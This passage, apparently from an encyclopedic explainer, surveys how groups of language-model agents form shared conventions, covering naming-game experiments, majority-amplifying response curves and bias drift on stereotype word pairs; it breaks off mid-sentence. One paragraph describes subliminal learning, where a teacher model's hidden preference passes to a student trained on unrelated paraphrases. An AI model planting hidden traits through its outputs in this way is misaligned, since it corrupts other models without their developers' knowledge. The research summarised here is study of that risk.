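# Social learning and majority influence in machine learning: how groups of models spread correct or incorrect conventions

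## What does it mean for models to learn from one another?

Social learning, in people and other animals, means picking up behaviour from others instead of working it out alone. In machine learning, the term covers any change in what a model says or does because of what other models, or other copies of the same model, said or did. A group of models that learn this way can settle on a shared name, opinion, answer or habit. That shared choice is a convention if each member makes it because the others do, whether or not a better choice exists. A convention can be a harmless accident, a correct answer or a mistake.

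### Models, agents and random draws

A language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training algorithms adjust these weights when the model makes mistakes on examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, but the prompt, the text the model receives as input, varies from one use to the next.

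In this field, an agent is one running copy of a model that produces outputs and can see some of the other agents' outputs. Fifty agents can share one set of weights and differ only in their prompts and the random sampling of their outputs.

At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible token (a word or part of one), and the software around it picks a token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly this choice favours the most likely token. In an example from the French developer Mistral's documentation, a model asked for a single word always answers "Dragon" at temperature zero, but at 0.2 it may also start with "Un", possibly on the way to "Unicorn". According to the tutorial site Real Python, even a temperature of zero does not make results fully deterministic, and some vendors have removed the setting from their newer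 models. A single answer is a poor guide to what an agent usually answers. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) therefore polled each agent five times per round and took the average vote as its opinion.

Models with similar output distributions give similar answers even when none has seen another's. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, put 96 prompts to 105 language models, eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the answers to "Name a tree", and "serendipity" made up 46% of the answers when the prompt said only to pick a word. Word frequency in ordinary text does not explain this agreement, because a sampler that followed it would give the models' favourite answer 12% of the time on average, whereas the models gave it 63% of the time. In the open models whose training stages Parikh could compare, the largest shift towards the common answers came when developers trained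 the model to imitate example replies. Parikh calls the pattern conformity, but conformity usually means moving away from the answer one would give alone, and these models all answered alone. Researchers need to know what agents answer in isolation before they can attribute a group's agreement to influence.

### Learning through the prompt and learning through training

Models can influence one another through two channels. In the first, called in-context learning, an agent reads other agents' outputs in its prompt and responds to them without any change to its weights. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) studied a very simple version of this in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*. They picked one agent at random, showed it the current opinions of all the others, asked which of two opinions it supported, and repeated this many times. The agents had no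 memory of earlier rounds, so opinions could persist in the group only through the list of current opinions shown to the next agent.

In *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, Tanaka (2026) calls the process mutual in-context learning, because each agent's evidence consists of other agents' random draws. In Tanaka's mathematical model, every agent has a probability for each name, and a listener shifts its probabilities a fixed fraction of the way towards the name it hears. If that fraction is 0.2, an agent split evenly between two names moves to 60–40 after hearing one of them once. It is then more likely to pass that name on, even if the speaker was also evenly split and produced the name by chance.

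Agents can copy procedures as well as names and opinions. In *From Solo to Social Learning*, Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026) let agents copy and revise one another's skill files, which are written instructions that an agent reads when it does a task. By the end, most agents' skills descended from one or two of the population's first revisions, even though no model weights had changed. These populations did no better than independent learners that used the same number of tokens. Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, report better results for some models. They gave groups of five agents a message board and no instruction to cooperate, and agents running on Google's Argon 4 raised their average score from 0.63 to 0.94 out of 1. The gap between the two studies is probably due in part to how they limited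 learning from peers. Each agent in the message-board study could make only a few measurements, but reading other agents' measurements did not count toward that limit. Jha's agents used up some of the budget they needed for the task each time they looked at a peer's work.

In the other channel, one model's outputs change another model's weights. A developer may train one model, the student, on text from another, the teacher, and the student can pick up more than the content. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) instructed a teacher to love a particular animal, had it paraphrase texts about other things, and trained a student on the paraphrases. The student's preference for the animal rose by up to 19 percentage points, and it rose even when the paraphrased text expressed dislike of the animal. Researchers call this effect subliminal learning. *Cross-Trait Transfer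 in Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that a student trained on a teacher's number sequences may acquire a related trait as well as, or instead of, the teacher's own. How general these effects are remains in dispute. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) ties subliminal learning to LoRA, an efficient method that adds a small set of weights to a model and trains only those.

A model can also train on its own samples. *TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, has a model answer each question 64 times. With no answer key, the method treats the most frequent answer as correct and rewards the samples that match it, which makes that answer more likely next time. The samples are generated independently, but their majority answer influences every later version of the model. A common mistake can become the majority answer. In one case from *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a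 study of models that read images, the answer in all 32 samples after this kind of training was "bird", but the correct answer was "hummingbird".

The channels differ in how long their effects last. Text in an agent's prompt has no effect after the prompt is gone, unless the text is saved in a record that a later agent reads. A change to a model's weights persists, and it can alter answers to questions that were not part of the training.

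In either channel, learners may rely on a shared signal, which is one piece of information that many of them use at the same time. It may be a popularity count, a common record such as a web page that every agent reads, or a common training target such as the majority answer in *TTRL*. An error on a page that ten agents read reaches all ten, whereas if each agent consults a different neighbour, one neighbour's odd answer misleads only one agent.

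### Names and sums

A convention can be correct or incorrect only if the task has a right answer. Suppose a group of agents has to name an object, and the options are "hdsad" and "vokhg", two of the invented labels in Tanaka's experiments. Neither label is better, so the group only needs to agree on one. But if the task is to add 17 and 26, and every agent answers 42 because the others do, the group has a wrong convention, since the sum is 43.

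The two kinds of question also give an agent different reasons to follow the majority. If most of a group says "vokhg", a newcomer that needs to be understood has good reason to say it too, simply because the majority does. When the question is a sum, the majority's answer is only evidence of the correct one. The strength of that evidence depends on how the others got their answers, and it may be very weak if they copied each other.

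El and colleagues ran groups of 32 agents on mathematical questions and political statements. Each mathematical question had one correct and one incorrect option. In one, the agents had to choose whether the distance between the foci of a certain hyperbola was 4√5 or 4√10 (it is 4√10). After eight rounds of messages, majorities that began wrong had become correct more often than majorities that began correct had become wrong. In the statistical model the researchers fitted to these exchanges, agents with the correct answer also had more influence on the others. On political statements, the groups often drifted towards the political right, but there is no answer key to show whether this was an improvement.

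Political opinions fit neither category comfortably, because people consider some of them better than others. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues therefore count a group as misaligned when it ends on the opposite side from the one it reaches when it starts evenly split. This measures how far social influence has displaced the group, not whether the group is wrong.

### The response curve

The response curve f(x) can summarise how strongly agents follow one another. It gives the probability that an agent chooses an option when a share x of the others it sees have chosen it. To measure it, Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, told an agent how many of the accounts it followed had shared a post and asked whether it would share the post too. They ran the identical prompt 200 times, and the fraction of yes answers gave one point on the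 curve. They then changed the number of accounts that had shared the post and repeated the process to get the other points.

The simplest of three recurring shapes is proportional copying, f(x) = x, which results when an agent picks one of the others at random and repeats its choice. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) reports something close to this on a public wiki that AI agents edited in June 2026. Where two wordings competed on a page, the chance that a newcomer used one of them rose nearly one-for-one with that wording's share, with slopes between 0.79 and 0.94.

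The curve can also amplify the majority. It is then S-shaped, so that an option with more than half the group attracts more than its share and an option with less than half attracts less. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, measured curves of this kind for choices with nothing to recommend either option. Their formula is

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1],

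where m is the lead of one option over the other, so m = 2x − 1, and β is the strength of majority-following. At an even split the slope of the curve in x is exactly β. Small leads grow when β is above 1 and shrink when it is below. In their later study with Bellina, De Marzo and colleagues added a term h for the model's own preference, which shifts the whole curve sideways.

The remaining shape has a floor. On the wiki, some agents wrote "CONFIRMED" in capitals 14% of the time even when the page showed only the lower-case form, because that is how the model writes anyway. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia describe this with a straight line that does not reach the corners,

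f(x) = μ_A + (1 − μ_A − μ_B)x,

where μ_A is the chance of writing form A when nobody else does, and μ_B is the same for form B. For names that the agents had coined on the wiki the two floors added up to only 0.09 on average. For typographic habits they came to 0.28.

Small differences in shape have large effects when agents respond to one another repeatedly. In this example, 60% of a group initially choose option A, and every agent chooses again in each round. The amplifying rule is x²/(x² + (1 − x)²), and the floors are 0.05 for A and 0.20 for B.

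| Expected share choosing A | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional copying | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Amplification of the majority | 60% | 69% | 84% | 96% |
| Copying with floors | 60% | 50% | 43% | 37% |

The amplifying rule squares the odds each round, so 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1, becomes 2.25 to 1, then about 5.1, then about 25.6. Tanaka's rule is the same for agents that sample at a temperature of one half, because lowering the temperature raises each probability to a power, here 2, and rescales. The formula with β = 2 also takes 60% to 69% in its first step. None of this depends on whether A is right. If A had started at 40%, the same rule would have cut it to 4% in three rounds.

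With floors, the share approaches μ_A/(μ_A + μ_B) in the long run, regardless of where it starts. In this example, that is 20%.

Proportional copying keeps a convention's expected share constant, but the actual share changes by chance because each agent's choice is a random draw. This random change is called drift, and it is larger in small groups. After one round, the share typically deviates by about 15 percentage points in a group of ten agents, compared with about 1.5 points in a group of a thousand.

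Whether an agent shares a post can depend on the post's content and the number of contacts who shared it, as well as the proportion who did. Baumann and Starnini found that agents almost never shared a post when 2 of their 10 contacts had, but did so with a probability between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had. Content mattered most when the social signal was weak. When one contact in three shared a post, agents passed on one about the right to own a gun 82% of the time and each of three other political posts at most 23% of the time. Baumann and Starnini tested one small model, so these numbers probably don't generalize far, but relying on proportions alone is probably risky for other models too.

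How information is presented also affects whether models follow the majority. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia found that most models followed the majority less strongly as the group grew. They doubted that poor counting was the reason, since the models did about equally well on simple counting tasks of different lengths. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) suggests that counting was the problem, because the weakening disappeared when the prompt gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an explicit tally. This is more direct evidence than the separate counting tasks, at least for GPT-4o, because the experiment changed the social task itself.

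### Where the ideas came from

Most of these ideas are older than language models. Social psychologists studied conformity in the 1950s, notably Solomon Asch, who tested how one person responds to a unanimous majority. Economists later described information cascades, in which people follow earlier choices and disregard their own information. Researchers who study animal behaviour and human culture asked when copying is beneficial. Theory and experiments described by Eichhorn and colleagues suggest that people and animals rely more on others when learning alone is difficult or risky, or when their own information is poor. But a group in which everyone copies makes no discoveries worth copying, a problem that Jha and colleagues trace to work from the 1980s.

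Physicists and computer scientists built the simple simulated agents. In the voter model, each agent copies a randomly chosen neighbour, which is proportional copying. In *Majority versus minority dynamics* (2003), groups of three agents adopt their local majority's view with probability p and their minority's view otherwise. The two effects balance at p = ⅔ rather than ½, because a winning minority converts two agents and a winning majority converts only one. In other simulations, beginning with Luc Steels's in the 1990s, agents invented and exchanged words, a setup that became known as the naming game.

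The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) extends this work to language models and reports that a voter model can describe consensus among them. In the older simulations, researchers chose the response curve and worked out its consequences. Nobody chooses the curve for language models, so researchers have to measure it first.

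## How does a group settle on one convention when none is better?

Researchers usually study this question with the naming game, in which agents meet in pairs and try to use the same name for an object. No agent sees what the whole group is doing. *Diversity, competition, extinction* (2010) describes Steels's original version, in which the agents had bodies, recognised objects by sight and gave them random names. Physicists later reduced the game to rules simple enough to analyse.

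### The classical game

In the version of Baronchelli, Felici and colleagues (2006), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, each agent keeps an inventory, a list of the words it knows for the object. All inventories start empty. At each step the program picks two agents at random, a speaker and a hearer, and they follow these rules:

1. The speaker picks a random word from its inventory, or invents one if the inventory is empty.
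2. If the hearer knows the word, the interaction succeeds, and both agents delete all their other words.
3. If the hearer does not know the word, the interaction fails, and the hearer adds the word to its inventory.

In a group of four agents, A invents "wabo" and says it to B, and C invents "fesi" and says it to D. Then A says "wabo" to C, which now knows both words. When C next speaks to B, it picks one of the two at random. If it picks "wabo", B already knows the word, so C deletes "fesi", and three of the four agents know only "wabo". If it picks "fesi", B learns that word too, and B and C both keep both words.

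The group always reaches consensus eventually. Suppose one agent speaks to each of the others twice and picks the same word every time. Each hearer knows the word by the end of the first meeting, so the second succeeds and leaves both agents with only that word. This sequence is very unlikely, but it can begin from any state, so the chance that it hasn't yet happened falls to zero as the game goes on.

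This proof gives no time scale. Baronchelli and colleagues estimated one from how words build up. Agents that have not yet heard a word invent their own, so a group of N agents soon has about N/2 different words. If each agent knows k of them, the hearer knows the speaker's word with a probability of about k/(N/2), or 2k/N. A failure adds one word to the group's total, and a success deletes about 2k. Gains and losses balance when 2k × 2k/N is about 1, so k is proportional to √N at the peak. The chance of success after t interactions is about 3t/N², and it reaches the level needed for this balance when t is proportional to N^1.5.

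Consensus follows on the same time scale, so a group ten times as large needs about 32 times as many interactions to reach it. For most of the game nearly every interaction fails, and then one word suddenly takes over. In larger groups, this takeover lasts for a smaller fraction of the game.

### The game played by language models

In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had language models play the game. Their standard group had 24 agents, all running the same model, and the possible names were ten letters of the alphabet. According to the article, each agent had a memory of its last five interactions instead of an inventory.

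In each interaction, two random agents chose a letter at the same time. The prompt described a game between Player 1 and Player 2 and asked which letter Player 1 should choose. Each player would gain 100 points if the letters matched and lose 50 if they did not. The prompt then listed the agent's recent interactions, with both players' choices and payoffs, and the agent's score across those interactions. The letters appeared in a new random order each time so that none could benefit from its position. The prompt did not mention a larger group, and agents received no reward for agreement across the group. The "Player 2" entries in an agent's history could come from five different agents.

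Groups running on the 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 and on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet all settled on a single letter, and all but the Llama 2 groups did so by round 15. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026), a later study by a team that includes the same three researchers, defines a round as N interactions, which would make 15 rounds equal to 360 interactions. Llama 3 groups also reached consensus with up to 200 agents and with all 26 letters, and the larger groups needed about as many rounds as the smaller ones.

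### A preference that appears only with experience

With the whole alphabet to choose from, Llama 3 agents strongly favoured "A" before any interaction, and their groups settled on "A". This needs no special explanation. Ashery and colleagues also found groups that favoured one name although their members had shown no preference. They first asked each model thousands of times to choose between Q and M with an empty memory, then ran 40 groups per model with the same two letters. The supplement to the preprint by Ashery and colleagues gives the counts:

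| Model | Chose M with an empty memory | Groups that settled on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |

The effect is clear for the Llama models but doubtful for Claude, whose 40 groups split 26 to 14. A fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

The researchers traced Llama 3.1's preference for M by examining an agent's first three choices. After a match, an agent repeated the name 99.4% of the time, and after a mismatch it switched to its partner's name 97.3% of the time. Two agents that mismatch in their first interaction therefore usually swap names, so neither name gains. The preference appears after an agent has mismatched once with each name. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M next 85% of the time. If the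 letters were interchangeable, an agent with the reverse history would choose Q 85% of the time, but it did so only 45% of the time. Across the likely histories, M's share at the third choice was 56%, and successful matches then reinforced its lead.

"Unbiased" here means unbiased on the first move, when an agent's memory is empty. A single agent already has a preference, which shows in how it responds to a mixed history. But testing agents on a few histories is not enough to predict which convention will win. After one interaction, Llama 3.1 agents leaned very slightly towards Q, yet every group ended on M. The outcome depends on which histories arise in the group, and those depend on what the other agents do.

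Instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, does not seem to be the cause. Ashery and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3.1 that had not been instruction-tuned. At first, it chose each of two random strings almost equally often, but by its second interaction, it chose one of them 63% of the time.

### Agreement with no preference at all

Tanaka asked whether a group would still agree if its members had no preference under any history. In the model, N agents choose among K labels. At each step a random speaker sends a message y to a random listener, whose probabilities for the labels, x, shift a fixed fraction α of the way towards it:

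x′ = (1 − α)x + αy.

The speaker does not change.

Suppose every agent begins with a probability of 1/K for each label. The tie breaks because agents exchange words, and each word is a single sample from the speaker's distribution. With ten agents, two labels and α = 0.5, if the first speaker happens to say "hdsad", the listener moves from 50–50 to 75–25 in favor of that label, and the group's average moves from 50–50 to 52.5–47.5. The other label would have produced the same lead in the other direction. If a speaker could send its whole distribution instead, the listener would receive exactly what it already had, and nothing would change however long the agents talked.

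To measure this, Tanaka takes the group's average probability for each label, squares these averages and adds them up. The total, U, is 1/K at an even split and 1 at consensus. One message changes the group's average x̄ by (α/N)(y − x), where x is the listener's distribution, so U changes by

ΔU = (2α/N) x̄·(y − x) + (α²/N²)|y − x|².

The first term averages to zero, because speakers and listeners come from the same group and a speaker's samples match its probabilities on average. The second term is a square and cannot be negative. In a balanced group, y has a 1 for one label and 0 for the rest, while x has 1/K everywhere. The squared distance between them is (1 − 1/K)² + (K − 1)/K², which simplifies to 1 − 1/K. A single sample therefore raises U by

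(α²/N²)(1 − 1/K).

In the example, the increase is 0.25/100 × ½, or 0.00125, and the shares of 52.5% and 47.5% give the same figure. Nothing pulls the group back to an even split, so its average wanders, and the random steps shrink toward zero only as the agents come to agree.

The same calculation gives a time scale. If the agents stay similar to each other, the sampling noise at any moment is about 1 − U. If the speaker sends m samples instead of one, the listener moves towards their average, which divides the noise by m. This gives

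dU/dt = (α²/(mN²))(1 − U),

with t counted in interactions. The distance from consensus, 1 − U, then shrinks exponentially, and it falls to 37% of its starting value after mN²/α² interactions, or mN/α² rounds. For N = 10, α = 0.5 and m = 1 this is 10/0.25 = 40 rounds, or 400 interactions. With two labels, U has by then risen from 0.5 to about 0.82, the value for a 90–10 split. Doubling the group doubles the number of rounds, as does sending two samples per message. Halving α quadruples it.

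The figure of 40 rounds is approximate because the formula assumes small steps. When α is large, Tanaka's simulations move towards consensus faster than the formula predicts. Consensus has been proved only for α = 1, which gives the voter model, where a label's chance of winning equals its starting share. For smaller α, the simulated groups settle on one label, but Tanaka has not proved that they must.

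Tanaka tested the predictions on groups of 2 to 32 agents running on GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The agents chose among three invented labels, saw the last ten labels they had heard, and received no points. In both models, the early growth of U fell roughly as 1/N², and the number of interactions to consensus grew roughly as N². In groups of four GPT-4o agents, longer messages slowed the early growth about as much as predicted. The evidence is weaker for consensus times than for early growth. There were five runs per group size, and the averages exclude runs that ended before reaching the threshold, which probably makes the slowest groups look faster than they were.

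A weak preference can operate alongside drift, and it decides the winner more reliably in large groups, where the sampling noise is smaller.

### How long agreement takes

Drift is slow because it has no direction. In a group of N models, chance moves a label's share by roughly 1/√N each round, and a random walk with steps of this size takes about N rounds to get from an even split to consensus.

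Agents that amplify the majority should agree much sooner than agents that rely on drift. Suppose the response curve has a slope of 2 at an even split, so that a small lead doubles each round. A group of 100 agents choosing at random typically starts with a lead of about 10 percentage points for one option, and a group of 10,000 with a lead of about 1 point. The larger group needs only three or four extra rounds to reach the same lead, because the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of N. In Tanaka's model, small leads grow at a rate of α(1/T − 1) per round when speakers sample at a temperature T below 1. With α = 0.5 and T = 0.5, the rate is 0.5. Drift's rate, α²/(mN), is 0.025 in a group of ten, which is 20 times slower, and it falls further as the group grows.

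The classical game amplifies leads too, as De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, show in a study that put language models into the game with inventories. They kept the classical rules but let a model decide, with a yes or no, whether the listener accepts a word. Two rates describe such a listener: π is the chance of a yes when the word is already in its inventory, and φ is the chance of a yes when it is not. The classical listener has π = 1 and φ = 0. When only two words are left, the lead u of one over the other changes as

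du/dt = (z/2)(3π − 2φ − 1)u,

where z is the share of agents that know both words. These agents are where the amplification comes from. They hear the more popular word more often, and each success makes them drop the other. For the classical listener the bracket equals 2, so leads grow. For a listener that says yes to everything, π and φ are both 1, the bracket is zero, and only drift remains.

Of the three small models in the study, only Mistral 7B stayed close to the classical listener at all temperatures. Llama 3.1 8B often accepted words it did not have, especially at high temperatures, and its groups took about four times as long to reach consensus at the highest temperature as at the lowest. Phi-3 14B often rejected words it did have. At the lowest temperature, its agents each accumulated more than 30 words, and typical groups had not agreed after 175,000 interactions. At the highest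 temperature, its rates made the bracket slightly negative, which should have prevented agreement, but the groups still agreed, possibly because they were small.

These rates may depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. The prompt was "Do we add w to the list?", with the proposed word in place of w, but after a yes both agents deleted all their other words, and after a no the listener added the word. A model that took the question literally would answer yes to new words and no to familiar ones, which is the reverse of the classical rule. De Nobili and colleagues acknowledge that other wordings could shift the rates but did not test any.

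The measured times differ in the way this reasoning suggests:

| Setting | Group sizes | Interactions to consensus grow roughly as |
|---|---|---|
| Tanaka, no points | 2 to 32 | N² |
| Baronchelli and colleagues, programmed agents | up to at least 10,000 | N^1.5 |
| De Nobili and colleagues, models as listeners | 50 to 150 | N^1.3 to N^1.6, by model |
| Ashery and colleagues, points for matching | up to 200 | N |

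The last row follows from the finding that larger groups needed about the same number of rounds as smaller ones. These agents repeated successes and switched after failures, so they probably amplified small leads. They also chose from a fixed list of ten letters, which shortens the phase of inventing and spreading N/2 words that causes much of the N^1.5 growth in the classical game. The exponents in the third row are imprecise, because the group sizes cover only a threefold range and averaging over temperatures hides a spread of 1.3 to 2.0 for Llama alone.

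All of these groups let any agent meet any other, which makes agreement easier. *A gentle introduction to the minimal Naming Game* (Baronchelli, 2017) explains that in the classical game, N agents arranged in a line need about N³ interactions to agree if they talk only to their neighbours. Passaro and colleagues studied the effect in groups of up to 100,000 agents. They could simulate groups this large because they used tables from an earlier study instead of running the models live. The tables list how likely each of four models is to choose each of two words given every possible memory. When each agent had only four neighbours, groups based on the model QwQ-32B took between 1.3 and 12 times as long to agree, depending on the words. Agreement is common in this game, but an incentive to match does not guarantee it. For two word pairs, "young/old" and "more/less", the Llama groups in which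 everyone could meet did not reliably reach consensus even within 100,000 rounds. On sparse networks, the Llama groups did converge for one of these pairs, apparently because repeated meetings let neighbours settle on the same word.

### Are the models just recalling the game?

The naming game has a large literature, and language models have probably been trained on much of it. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the 2025 result may therefore reflect this training rather than a discovery. They also object that after a successful match, the simulation code deletes all of an agent's names except the one that matched, which makes later matches on that name more likely whatever the model does.

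To test whether models were recalling a known game, researchers described it to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether it resembled a known theory, what to do after a success and how the game would end. Most models recognised a coordination game and recommended repeating the successful choice. Fewer predicted that all the players would converge on one choice.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, defend pruning as a standard part of the game and argue that the interesting question is how pairs that have agreed on different names come to share one. This does not answer the objection that pruning helps produce the result. Tanaka's experiments answer it better, because those agents saw only an unpruned list of labels they had heard, and their groups still agreed.

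The reply makes a stronger case against the claim that the models were merely recalling a known strategy. When asked whether they were playing against one player or a whole population, the models always answered one player. Repeating a successful choice works well with one partner, but in a group, agents that did so rigidly would lock different pairs into different names and prevent consensus. Knowing about coordination games also gives an agent no reason to choose M over Q. When Llama 3.1 groups started in full agreement on Q, they switched to M without any outside push, whereas an agent applying the textbook strategy would have stayed with Q. Committed minorities could also overturn settled names, which would not be expected if the models were following a memorised script.

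The reply goes too far, though, in treating the one-partner answers as a sign that the models were not using prior knowledge. There is a large literature on repeated two-player games, and the models may well have learned from it to repeat what works and copy a partner after a mismatch. Barrie and Törnberg have shown that models have prior knowledge of this kind of game, but not that this knowledge drives their choices. Even if it does, it explains how one agent responds to its partners, while the name the group settles on still depends on the interactions.

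Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, propose a way to test whether that name is arbitrary. They would run a group many times from similar starting conditions and count an outcome as a norm only if other runs settle on something else. The ten-letter games meet this test because different letters won in different runs. Llama 3's choice between Q and M does not, because all 40 groups ended on M, even though a group that starts in agreement on Q stays there. Anagnou and Salge also argue that experiments that write the stakes into the prompt cannot reveal what stakes, if any, the models bring with them. The 2025 prompt wrote in stakes by offering points. Tanaka's prompt offered none and the groups still agreed, so points are not necessary for agreement, at least in small groups.

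## Which convention wins?

When agents have no preference, drift determines which convention wins, and two labels that start out equally common win about equally often. Most models have at least a slight preference, though, and the winner then depends on whether it is strong enough to overcome the drift.

### Luck against preference

Tanaka ran groups of GPT-4o agents that could call an object either "Dog" or "Cat". The winning name varied from run to run in groups of 8, but "Cat" won consistently in groups of 800. The agents presumably had a slight preference for "Cat" in both cases, but it reliably decided the outcome only in the large groups.

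To model a slight preference, Tanaka multiplies a speaker's odds of saying the favoured label by e^h. If h = 0.02, a speaker that is evenly split says the favoured label 50.5% of the time. The other symbols keep their meanings: N is the group size, α is how far a listener moves towards what it hears, and m is the number of samples in a message. Let p be the group's average probability for the favoured label. In one round, the preference raises p by about

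αh·p(1 − p),

whatever the size of the group. Drift moves p up or down at random, with a variance per round of about

(α²/(mN))·p(1 − p),

which shrinks as the group grows. Dividing the push by the variance gives a single number,

Γ = mNh/α,

and from an even split the favoured label wins with a probability of about 1/(1 + e^(−Γ)). If Γ is far below 1, the result is close to a coin toss. If it is far above 1, the preference almost always decides. The crossover comes at a group size of about

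N_c = α/(m|h|).

In words, a preference decides the outcome once the group size, multiplied by the strength of the preference and the number of samples per message, clearly exceeds the listener's step. With h = 0.02, α = 0.5 and one sample per message, the crossover is at 25 agents:

| Group size | Γ | Chance that the favoured label wins |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.32 | 58% |
| 25 | 1 | 73% |
| 100 | 4 | 98% |
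| 800 | 32 | almost 100% |

α is in the denominator because the push grows in proportion to α, while the variance grows with α². When agents learn faster from each other, the variance therefore grows more than the push, and the same preference has less influence on which convention wins.

In a large group, a slight preference for one label can overcome a poor start. If the group's initial probability of using the favoured label is 10% instead of 50%, then in the same model the label has a 13% chance of winning among 8 agents, 55% among 100 and more than 99% among 800. This holds only if, apart from that preference, agents copy each label in proportion to how often they encounter it. If they copy the majority label disproportionately often, a label that starts far behind may have no chance of winning, however large the group.

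### Preferences that grow, appear or reverse

Tanaka's h does not depend on what an agent has heard, but real models can prefer one word with an empty memory and another after a few interactions, as Llama 3.1 did with Q and M. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) recorded how likely Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, Microsoft's Phi-4 and the Qwen model QwQ-32B were to choose each word given every possible memory. Their agents earned points for matching, chose between two words and remembered up to five interactions. Each interaction can go four ways, because the agent and its partner each choose one of the two words, so there are 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 possible memories. Passaro and colleagues later reused the resulting tables of probabilities. Groups simulated from the tables behaved much like groups of live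 models.

The eleven word pairs, such as "man/woman" and "Black/White", came from a benchmark of social stereotypes. In groups of 24, interaction changed the agents' initial preferences in three ways:

- It amplified some of them. Llama and GPT-4o agents began with a preference for "Mexican" over "American", and their groups chose "Mexican" more often still.
- It created preferences where none existed. Agents running on the same two models were neutral between "White" and "African", but their groups favoured "African".
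- It reversed others. Llama agents with an empty memory preferred "straight" to "gay", and their groups settled on "gay".

Programmed agents with a fixed preference show only the first effect. The other two occur only when agents' preferences change with what they remember. The winning convention also depends on the model. All four models had nearly the same initial preference between "her" and "his", but QwQ and Phi-4 groups converged on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama groups converged on "his".

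Flint and colleagues call these effects "collective misalignment", meaning a gap between what an agent prefers alone and what its group settles on. The term does not imply a conflict with human values, and they take no position on which word in a pair is better.

Larger groups were more predictable for every model and word pair that reached consensus. GPT-4o groups chose "African" over "White" in 59.9% of runs with 3 agents, 72.0% with 10, 98.1% with 100 and virtually all with 1,000. For Llama and the pair "short/tall", two agents were enough to make chance irrelevant, while for QwQ and "Black/White", chance still affected the winner in groups of up to about 10,000. Which word wins can also depend on group size. Llama's reversal from "straight" to "gay" appeared only in groups of six or more, so a developer who tested one agent, or a group of five, would have predicted the wrong winner for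 a group of 24.

In Tanaka's formula, the logarithm of the winner's odds equals Γ, so it should grow in proportion to group size. In a rough check against the GPT-4o figures, it grew about fourfold between 10 and 100 agents, from 0.9 to 3.9, instead of tenfold. A likely reason is that agents who receive points for matching amplify early leads. Luck then matters mainly at the start, where a typical chance lead shrinks as 1/√N, so making the group ten times as large strengthens preference relative to luck only about threefold. Both studies show the crossover, but the group size at which it happens depends on how the agents respond to each other.

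For very large groups, Flint and colleagues left out chance altogether. If x_k is the share of agents with memory k, it changes as

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j),

where P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. The first term counts agents that leave memory k, and the second counts agents that arrive at it. The researchers then asked whether a few dissenters would die out or multiply in a group that had already agreed. For some pairs, dissenters multiply when the group has agreed on the less favoured word, so only the favoured word can last. For others, both agreements are stable. A large group that starts with empty memories still ends on the favoured word, but one that has somehow agreed on the other word stays there. For Llama and "less/more", dissenters multiply in either case, which explains why large Llama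 groups never agree on one of those words.

These results come from a simple game with two words and one model per group. In a variant where agents also gave short justifications for their choices, groups still developed preferences that their members lacked, and these preferences grew with group size. It is not yet known whether reversals also occur in conversation.

### When the agents run on different models

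Developers often combine a strong model with cheaper ones, so the models in a group may have different preferences and habits. *Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of 24 agents, with eight each from a large, a medium and a small model of the same family. Each agent remembered the last 20 labels it had heard. Before the game, the researchers filled this memory with a meaningless label assigned to the agent's model, for example "fmhja" for Claude Opus 5, "hdsad" for Sonnet 5 and "vokhg" for Haiku 4.5. They rotated the labels among the models across trials. The prompt offered no points and did not ask for agreement.

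The researchers ran 108 trials for each of seven model families: OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, Google's Gemini and Gemma 4, Anthropic's Claude 5, and Qwen 2.5 and 3.5. In all seven, the strongest model's label won most often, followed by the medium model's and then the weakest model's. In groups with twelve agents from each of two models, the stronger model's label won 67% to 83% of trials, depending on the family. When the researchers mixed three models of about 30 billion parameters from different families, the labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of trials, with no clear winner.

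Since no label was better than another, knowledge of the right answer cannot explain this. Minegishi and colleagues explain it by how strongly a model amplifies the majority in its own memory, which they call its assertion strength, w. If a label fills a share m of an agent's memory and one other label fills the rest, the agent says the first with a probability of

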